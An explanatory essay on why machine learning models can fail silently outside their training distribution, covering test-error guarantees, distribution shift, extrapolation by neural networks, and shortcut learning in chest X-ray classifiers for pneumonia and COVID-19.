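# Why machine learning can be arbitrarily wrong outside its training data, and why its successes are hard to explain

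## What a test score guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Machine learning makes software from examples instead of written rules. To get a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer collects thousands of photographs labelled with the right answer, and a search procedure looks for a formula, called a model, that reproduces those answers. Models are now used to read X-rays, forecast the weather and write text. They are often very accurate on cases that resemble their examples, but nothing in the search limits how wrong they can be on other cases, and the output usually looks the same for both kinds of case. The success of large models is also hard to explain. A large model has millions of adjustable numbers or more, enough to memorise its examples outright, and classical theory does not explain why it still does well on new ones.

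### Fitting and testing

Each example pairs an input x (the photograph) with an answer y, called a label. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A second function, the loss, measures how bad an output is when the right answer is y. Training runs through the examples in small batches and changes the parameters slightly after each batch to lower the average loss. The engineer wants a low average loss over all the cases the model will be used on, and the average over the training examples is only a stand-in for that.

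A model's accuracy on its training examples can be worthless as a guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a program that stores its training examples and looks up the answers. If every input is unique, the program can score perfectly on those examples but can only guess at an input it has not stored. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and count the finished model's errors on them. The fraction wrong estimates the true error rate, which nobody can observe directly, much as the average height of a few hundred people estimates the average height in a country.

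We can't estimate heights in Peru from a sample of Norwegians, though. The theory therefore assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the cases met in use are all drawn independently from one source, called the training distribution, which assigns a probability P(x, y) to each pair of input x and answer y.

If the assumption holds, the guarantee is strong. It comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n test cases and any margin t, in the two-sided form that the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use,

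P( |test error − true error| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting n = 10,000 and the right-hand side to 5% gives t = 0.0136. A model that makes 300 errors on 10,000 held-out cases therefore has a true error rate between about 1.6% and 4.4%, at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case margin, and for error rates as low as 3% the usual normal approximation gives about a third of a percentage point either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so the guarantee is the same for a model with ten parameters as for one with ten billion, and it requires no understanding of how the model works.

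The guarantee holds only if the engineer fixed the model before looking at the test cases. If she uses the score to design a second model and tests it on the same cases, the second model depends on the test set and the inequality no longer covers it. Even without such leakage, twenty models tested on one set each have a 5% chance of a misleading score. Those chances may add up to 100%, so the calculation no longer rules out a misleading score among them. Dive into Deep Learning adds that this worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice. The score is also an average over the 10,000 test cases, so it doesn't reflect failures too rare to appear among them.

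### When the cases change

A more basic limit is that the inequality applies to only one distribution. If the cases in use come from another, the 1.4 points still hold for the old source but guarantee nothing about the new one. Any such difference is called a distribution shift, and it helps to ask which part of P(x, y) has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons, where a cat is still a cat but looks different. In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes, but the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before. This happens every winter with a program that guesses illnesses from symptoms, because influenza becomes common but its symptoms don't change.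 In concept shift, the rule itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, Americans have different names for the same soft drink in different parts of the country, so a program that learned the word in one region will be wrong in another.

Real cases can be messier than the definitions. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company used donations from university students as its healthy examples. A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits, and it would have scored just as well on held-out samples from the same collection. Those differences would largely vanish among the older men the test was meant for. According to the textbook, standard corrections probably could not have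 repaired the data.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three kinds to deal with. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers, because the learning procedure has no access to what changed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which everything people called a cat becomes a dog and the reverse, while the stream of photographs stays the same. The classifier would then be wrong every time it used to be right, and a monitor comparing today's photographs with last year's would detect no difference.

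This is a pure case of silent failure: a wrong output that neither the system nor its monitoring flags as doubtful. More ordinary shifts can also cause it. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will give one of those answers for a photograph of a bicycle. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, estimating how likely it is to be right, but that score is fitted to the same examples, so its guarantee has the same limits. The failure becomes visible only when someone finds out the true answers.

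### What "arbitrarily wrong" claims

"Arbitrarily wrong" means that the training data alone put no bound on a model's error on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The error need not always, or even usually, be large. A model may do very well on such inputs, but the training data alone give no reason to expect that it will.

Chen and Xia (2026) put the point in terms of probability theory in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region of inputs to which it gives some probability. The training distribution determines the rule P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the input, only inside its support. Any values of P(y | x) outside the support are compatible with that distribution, so an average of the rule over inputs there can take any possible value. More training data or test cases from the same source do not help,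 because they are compatible with every way of extending the rule beyond the support. For a classifier, "arbitrarily wrong" therefore means an error rate of anything up to 100%, while for a model that predicts a number, such as a temperature, the error has no upper limit.

A weaker guarantee is possible when inputs are rare in training but not absent. If the rule linking inputs to correct answers has not changed, one can correct for a change in the inputs by weighting each training case by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The error rate in use is then at most the largest such ratio times the old error rate. For example, if a model has a true error rate of 1% and no kind of case becomes more than 20 times as common, its error rate in use cannot exceed 20%. At a ratio of 100, the bound reaches 100% and is useless, and for a case that never occurred in training,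 the ratio is infinite. The bound also assumes that the rule is unchanged, which no amount of training data can confirm for the new conditions.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known attempt to say more comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A domain, for them, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new user, whose mail is different. For classifiers with two possible answers they prove that

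error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + ½ × distance + λ.

The held-out test supplies the first term. The distance between the old and new inputs is defined relative to the class of models from which training selects. Any two models in the class disagree with each other on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of models, is half the distance. Estimating it requires inputs from both domains but no answers. In practice, one trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new, and if it does badly, the domains are close. (The full theorem has another term for the sampling error in this estimate.) If some pair of models agrees on every old input and disagrees on every new one, half the distance is 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100% on new inputs.

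The last term, λ, is the sum of the best joint model's errors in the old and new domains, where the best joint model is the one in the class that makes this sum smallest. The fitted model's error in the new domain is at most the best joint model's error there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the old domain by at most half the distance. In the old domain, the models can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with the best joint model's errors in the two domains adding up to λ.

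One of the two error rates that make up λ is for the new domain, so computing λ requires labels from that domain. In the example where the cat and dog labels are swapped, the photographs stay the same, so the distance is zero. But every model is right about each picture under exactly one of the two labeling rules, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ = 1. An engineer who looked only at the training error and the distance would find both low, even though the model is now almost always wrong. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some model does well in both domains, which they regard as the relevant case for adaptation. They say that where no such model exists, training on the old domain cannot be expected to yield a good model for the new one.

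In later work, Chen and Xia show that a successor to this bound, with an explicit term for the change in the rule, cannot be estimated once the two supports differ. Their replacement matches each old input with nearby new ones and compares the answers. They tested it on a public competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes change state, with 60 enzyme families as the training domain and 120 others as new domains. The estimated bound followed the actual error well, and most of the difficulty came from differences in the rule between families. On a harder image task the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the error. But the method needs labelled samples from both domains, and anyone who has those can measure the error in the new domain directly. The method therefore helps explain why a model fails there but gives little advance warning.

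### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, argued that even a cleverer training procedure cannot do better on unseen cases without assuming something. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible outcomes. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one outcome, one right in two, and neither right in the last. Its average error is one half, the same as coin-tossing. The general no-free-lunch theorem says that if every possible rule counts equally, every learning algorithm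 has the same expected error on cases outside its training set. Wolpert illustrated this with cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing between algorithms by their scores on held-out parts of the training data. Averaged equally over all possible rules, it does no better than picking the algorithm with the worst score. He also concluded that a low training error, a simple class of models and a large training set do not together make a low error on unseen cases probable.

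Hoeffding's inequality would still hold if the labels of unseen cases were random. A held-out test would then nearly always give an error rate close to 50%, which would be correct.

Following a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all rules equally assumes that the cases seen so far carry no information about the rest. Under that assumption nothing can be learned, so all algorithms tie. Wolpert had argued that the users of an algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify his own weighting and has not done so. That seems right, and Wolpert himself did not claim that algorithms perform equally in practice. A weaker claim holds without any weighting: for any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well.

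Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that most standard algorithms depend on a set of candidate rules as well as the data. The user expresses her assumptions about the problem by choosing the candidates. Given that choice, theory can show that minimising the error on the examples is better than maximising it, and that cross-validation is better than its reverse. The assumptions still need support, and so does whatever supports them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped that regress, only to have replaced a postulate about the whole universe with a question about the task at hand, which working scientists argue about anyway.

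Candidate rules can all predict very well wherever there are examples and still give different predictions for inputs outside the training distribution. To choose among them, the user must assume something about how the rule continues beyond the examples, and a high score on the held-out test is no evidence for that assumption.

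## A network trained on one stretch of a sine wave

A sine wave is a convenient test of what a network does beyond its examples, because we know how the wave continues. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a neural network on 128 points of sin(x) between −π and π, one full wave, with no noise in the answers. The network had five layers of 256 simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its average error was 0.3% between −π and π, and 155.9% on the next wave, between π and 3π.

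These percentages are the mean size of the error divided by the mean size of the sine, so a model that always output zero would score 100%. The network did worse, scoring about the same as a flat line at −1, which would score 157%.

An identical network was trained on the same points, but with sin x and cos x as its inputs instead of x. Its error was about 0.3% in both ranges. The two networks would have scored the same on a held-out test between −π and π, but on the next wave the error of the network given x was about 520 times as large.

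The second network succeeded because its inputs, sin x and cos x, are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle x. The point goes round once between −π and π, then passes through the same positions between π and 3π, so the second wave gives the network no new inputs. This test is a little easy, since sin x is also the right answer and the network only has to copy it. Aguilar and colleagues also tried sin(x)cos(2x), with sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as inputs. No weighted sum of those four numbers gives the answer, and a least-squares fit to them was off by about 82% outside the training range, while a network with the same inputs was off by only 2.5%.

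Pretrained models depended on their inputs in the same way. TabPFN predicts new rows of a table from labelled ones without changing its parameters. Its error on the second wave was 226.2% with x as the input and 0.1% with sin x and cos x. But coordinates that simplify the rule are not always enough. Aguilar and colleagues took noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, and a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN had an error of 85.4% with the same logarithms. The logarithms of the new inputs were still larger than any in the training range, and TabPFN does not extrapolate.

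TimesFM, a pretrained model that forecasts time series, did better on the sine wave from the start, with an error of 8.9% on the raw values and 1.0% with sin x and cos x added. But Aguilar and colleagues also gave it values of the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

which stays within 0.007 of the sine between −π and π and then climbs to about 796 at 3π, where the sine is zero. TimesFM continued these values as a wave. Its forecast was within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial that had supplied the data. Its pretraining had evidently left it with a preference for waves, which was right for one function and wrong for the other.

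### How a network continues past its data

One common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. With a single input x, its graph is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. Combining many such units, in one layer or several, gives a graph made of connected straight pieces. The number of kinks is finite, so beyond the last one the graph continues forever as a straight line.

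Suppose a network of ReLU units has learned x² almost perfectly between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2. If the network's last linear piece continues with that slope, the network predicts 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. At x = 100 it predicts 199 instead of 10,000. The error grows without limit as x increases, and measuring the fit between 0 and 1 would not reveal it.

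More examples from the same range do not fix the errors outside it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve ReLU units and counted the kinks in each. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the kinks, and placing a kink where there are no examples does not reduce the training error.

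A chain of straight pieces must eventually become a single line, but its last kink could in principle lie far beyond the data, leaving room for the network to follow the curve a while longer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this doesn't happen under certain conditions. Let f be the network, v any direction from the origin and t the distance travelled along it. Then, for any further step h,

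f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t grows,

where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The slope comes within any margin δ of β once t is of the order of 1/δ. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error, in an idealised limit where the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. Real networks are neither, so Xu and colleagues also trained finite ones of various depths and widths. Just outside the data, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions. These networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

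When the true rule is a straight line, or a flat plane in several dimensions, this tendency helps. Xu and colleagues proved, in the same idealised limit, that the network then converges to the right rule everywhere, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In experiments that broke this condition, by restricting some of the inputs to one sign or holding one input constant, the error outside the data became much larger even though the rule was still linear.

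The sine network in the opening experiment used a different unit, tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show that networks of such units approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. The rate depends on the fitted weights, so the result alone does not determine how soon the curve levels off. Aguilar and colleagues' network did level off eventually, while the sine kept going up and down. With either type of unit, the network's design determines the general shape of the continuation, and the data affect only details such as its slope or height.

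### Why confidence can grow with distance

The same geometry can make a classifier confident in wrong answers. Rocha and colleagues credit Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) with showing that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and a gap g between their scores, the usual formula gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). In a ReLU network the scores are piecewise linear too, so beyond the last kink in some direction, the gap at distance t is a + bt for some constants a and b. Unless b is zero, the gap grows without limit in favour of one class, and the confidence tends to 1. If the gap is simply t, the confidence is 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99995 at t = 10. With more than two classes, the confidence also tends to 1 whenever one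 score has a steeper slope than all the others.

No training example that far out supports the leading class. It leads because its line happens to be steeper, so a rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a human would let these through. But a tanh network's scores level off, so its confidence settles below 1, though possibly at a high value. In many applications, inputs are also bounded. Pixel brightness has a maximum, for instance, so an unfamiliar photograph may not be far enough out for the last straight piece to matter.

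### What more data can settle

Suppose an engineer has two candidate rules, P₁ and P₂, and wants to know which of them produced her data. Over the training inputs, the root-mean-square difference between the rules is at most ε. She has n measured answers, each with independent normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on these data can identify the right rule with a probability above

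Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

in both cases, that is, whichever of the two rules is true. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The formula can be explained geometrically. The n answers form one point in n-dimensional space, and each rule predicts a point there. If the rules differ by as much as ε allows, their predictions are about √n · ε apart. Noise typically moves the observed point a distance σ from the true prediction in each direction. The best test chooses the prediction nearer to the observed point, and it fails when noise moves that point more than halfway towards the wrong prediction.

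With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 69% at n = 100 and 98% at n = 1,600. The sine and the polynomial are harder to tell apart, because they differ by only about 0.0016 on average between −π and π. With the same noise, no method could identify the right one from 128 points more than 54% of the time, and reaching 98% would take about 62,500 points. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, this limit applies even if all the candidate rules are smooth and simple.

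Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the formula sets no limit in the original sine experiment, because the data had no noise. A single exact measurement near x = π would distinguish the sine from the polynomial. The network still failed because training stops at some set of weights with a low error on the examples, regardless of how those weights continue the curve, and doesn't compare the sine with the polynomial.

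If two rules agree exactly in the training range, ε is zero and the limit is 50% no matter how large n is. In one of Aguilar and colleagues' examples, one rule equals zero everywhere, and the other equals zero up to the edge of the data and then rises in a straight line. Telling them apart requires either an assumption or data from beyond the edge.

A little data from outside the training range can help a lot. Aguilar and colleagues used 200 slightly noisy points from a sine wave between −π and 0 to compare four kinds of formula: a combination of sine and cosine, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation within the training range chose the sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials, or 81%, and one of the polynomials in the rest. Scoring the formulas on 100 points between 0 and π gave the right choice every time. With 25 points from a strip outside the training range,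 the choice was right 82% of the time when the strip was 5% as wide as that range and 99% when it was 20% as wide. However, the four candidates included the right kind of formula, which an engineer with a new problem can't take for granted.

### New inputs that are outside the data but familiar

A reader may object that models often extrapolate well, if extrapolating means making predictions outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and the line segment between any two points in the region. For numbers on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest. In many dimensions, almost every new input lies outside the hull of the training data, so models extrapolate all the time.

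A simplified calculation shows why. If there are 1,000 training examples with 10,000 independent features each, a new example from the same source has a 999 in 1,001 chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values on any one feature. The chance of doing so on all 10,000 is (999/1,001)^10,000, or about two in a billion, and the requirement for lying inside the hull is even stricter. The features of real images are far from independent, so this figure doesn't apply to them, but the hull of a real data set is also a tiny part of the space.

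As the objection says, leaving the hull need not cause errors. The new examples in this calculation come from the training distribution, so the guarantee from a held-out test covers them whether they are inside or outside the hull. That guarantee didn't cover the sine network's second wave, because the training distribution gave it no probability. A network can also fail inside the hull. If the training examples lie between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10, the hull contains 5, but the data give no information about what happens there.

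The distance between raw inputs can also be a poor guide to which ones a network treats as similar. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a 2020 theorem by Pedro Domingos about models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. In the limit of very small steps, such a model's prediction for a new input equals its prediction before training plus a contribution from every training example. An example contributes more when the model's error on it was large during training, and when changing the weights would affect the outputs for that example and the new input in similar ways. Two photographs with very different pixels can be close in this second sense, which may help to explain good results outside the hull. But an input that looks ordinary to a person may also be far from every training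 example in the same sense.

### Building in the right structure

The network with sin x and cos x as inputs did extrapolate, and the same approach works on more useful problems. Xu and colleagues studied networks that find the shortest route through a graph, a set of points joined by links of given lengths. For each point, the standard method repeatedly adds the length of each incoming link to the best distance found so far for the neighbour it comes from, and keeps the minimum. If the network's design includes taking the minimum, it only has to learn addition, which is linear and so extrapolates correctly. Such networks did well on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths. Networks that summed over the neighbours instead had to learn the minimum from examples, and they did much worse outside the training range.

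Real measurements give similar results. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and it is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets that orbit closer than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. A neural network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%. Least squares on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network trained on the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, because it did not stay linear beyond its training data.

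Built-in structure is an assumption, and a wrong one can be hard to detect. In an artificial periodic problem with four inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave one network sines and cosines of the right frequency and another sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Outside the training range, the error was 0.008 with the right frequency, 0.258 with the wrong one, and 0.554 for a network given neither. Inside the range, the network with the wrong frequency had a smaller error than the one with the right frequency, 0.004 against 0.008, so it would have scored better on a held-out test from that range. In a related problem where the four inputs interact, supplying the right structure for only some of them gave worse results than supplying none.

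Rocha and colleagues go further in their September 2026 preprint. They claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. They don't count a fitted approximation, however accurate it is. On this account, ReLU networks can continue a straight line but fail to continue x², because they are made of straight lines.

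That fits the examples with simple formulas, but the general claim is disputable. If "generalises" means giving exactly the right answer, the claim is close to a definition. If it means being accurate enough to use, one of Aguilar and colleagues' own experiments counts against it. They trained an image classifier to find tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals and tested it on samples from another, where the tissue stains had different colours. The classifier ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one about 99.8% of the time on images like those in training, but 75.4% of the time at the new hospital. After they converted every image to one standard staining, the figure at the new hospital was 98.4%. Simply rescaling each image's colours worked just as well. The classifier was still a fitted network and did not contain an exact theory of what a tumour looks like.

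Rocha and colleagues could fairly reply that the correction made the new images resemble the training data, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. But that also means a fitted model can be useful in new conditions if someone knows which differences to remove. It is easier to accept the preprint's narrower rule that a prediction is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. An exact formula elsewhere in the system does not make that prediction reliable far from the training data.

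## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

The tumour classifier did worse at a new hospital because the images there had different colours. The problem is harder when a hospital's images look different and its patients are also ill more often, because a model can then predict illness from how an image looks.

The best-known case concerns pneumonia. *CheXNet* (2017), by Rajpurkar and colleagues, presented a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average radiologist in their comparison. They trained it on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt the network to test whether it would work at other hospitals. They used the NIH X-rays along with 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807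 from a hospital network in Indiana.

Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the AUCs below are for patients kept out of training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
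|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at either NIH or Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. They also scored lower on X-rays from Indiana, but that drop was within the margin of error, which was wide because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

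The network trained on both sources (last row) scored 0.931 on a mixture of their images, but on either source alone it did about as well as a network trained only on that source. Pooling the data had hardly improved its ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones within a hospital.

The difference arose because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the mixture. A separate network trained to identify the hospital made 14 errors on 30,450 X-rays from the two sources. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but the network could identify the source without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

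### How a shortcut arises

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not once the model is in use. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays. At A, 5% of the patients have pneumonia and the technicians use a round marker. At B, 40% have pneumonia and the marker is square. The training set then contains 4,500 X-rays of patients with pneumonia, and 4,000 of them have a square marker.

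If a model gives a probability p of pneumonia, the usual loss is −ln p when the patient has it and −ln(1 − p) when the patient doesn't. A model that can't tell the images apart does best by outputting 22.5% every time, for an average loss of 0.533. A model that uses only the marker can output 5% for round markers and 40% for square ones, which lowers the loss to 0.436. Training will therefore make the output depend on the marker, even though the marker has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

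A real network would use the lungs as well. Suppose a shadow is visible in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others, at both hospitals. Seeing a shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4, and seeing none divides them by 4. The best predictions from both features are:

| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Square marker | 73% | 14% |
| Round marker | 17% | 1% |

These probabilities are correct for hospitals A and B, so using them raises the AUC on a held-out test with images from both, from 0.80 for a model that uses only the shadow to 0.88. Within either hospital, every image has the same marker, so both models have an AUC of 0.80. Zech and colleagues' pooled network showed the same pattern.

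Hospital C then adopts the model. There, 5% of patients have pneumonia and the technicians use square markers. The model gives a patient with a shadow a 73% chance of pneumonia, when the right figure is 17%. It gives no sign of the error, so the staff may discover it only after the model is in use. Testing on data from a hospital left out of training could have revealed the error beforehand.

Zech and colleagues also tested this mechanism directly. They built five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on held-out patients from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and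 0.683. The Indiana scores are rough, but this is better evidence than the original comparison, where the hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software, for instance, counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network told portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one kind stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images later.

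### The COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. This is like the two-hospital example with rates of 100% and 0%, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising the source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same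 region. Those networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on the other collection. Performance fell in the same way for simpler networks, and for networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they tried swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the odds rose by a factor of about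 700.

These few edited images show that the networks could depend heavily on such features, but not how often they did. DeGrave and colleagues concluded, partly by inference, that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, if more men than women have the disease everywhere, a network that recognises a patient's sex will pass an external validation without detecting the disease. They found that networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, which could serve as a similar shortcut.

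In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies from the first nine months of 2020 on detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after an initial screening and 61 after a further quality check. They judged that none of the models in those 61 studies was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both. These problems were not limited to shortcut learning, but *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names it as one major reason for the lack of usable models.

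The shortcuts in a dataset seem to depend on how people put it together. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for one possible shortcut at a time. Sharpness and contrast each helped to separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals.

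### Radiology models since then

Recent external validations are more encouraging, though not uniformly. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested five types of network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Their AUCs were only 0.009 to 0.027 lower on two collections from other institutions, one of them the NIH X-rays, than on held-out images from the training institution. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies of CT and MRI models. In the two studies from 2025, the AUC for prostate cancer fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and the accuracy for classifying bone metastases fell from 92.3% to 91.1%.

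*NeuroPlast* reports a large drop for a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, whose accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on a database from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught 99.4% of the pneumonias but wrongly flagged about 41% of the normal X-rays. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones regardless of the cut-off between them, was 0.949. The model therefore ranked patients well, but its cut-off was wrong for the new images. A small drop in AUC in other studies doesn't rule out the same failure. A skin-cancer model in the same study caught 45.2% of melanomas in data from Vienna, where its training images came from, but 18.6% in data from Barcelona.

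A model can perform worse on a new data set even when the data come from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution whose dates overlapped. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had supplied the training data, and 0.67 on the second.

Current chest X-ray models, including large general-purpose ones, still rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy unchanged. Tests with these edited images showed that the models use signs of one disease as evidence for another. Adding the images to the training data removed this shortcut, but this fix requires someone to suspect the shortcut first.

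### Fifty networks that differed only in the random seed

In the two-hospital example, the marker improves predictions for the training distribution, so every well-trained network should use it. Sometimes the training data don't determine which feature a network will use. If every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia showed both a shadow and a square marker, and no other X-ray showed either, a network that used the shadow and one that used the marker would both score perfectly on a held-out test. Which network we got would depend on details of the training that nobody chose for that purpose.

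D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that many models score equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues had written in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that only some of the models that do well on such a test solve the problem in the intended way.

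To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The table gives their average accuracy and its standard deviation across the copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
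|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

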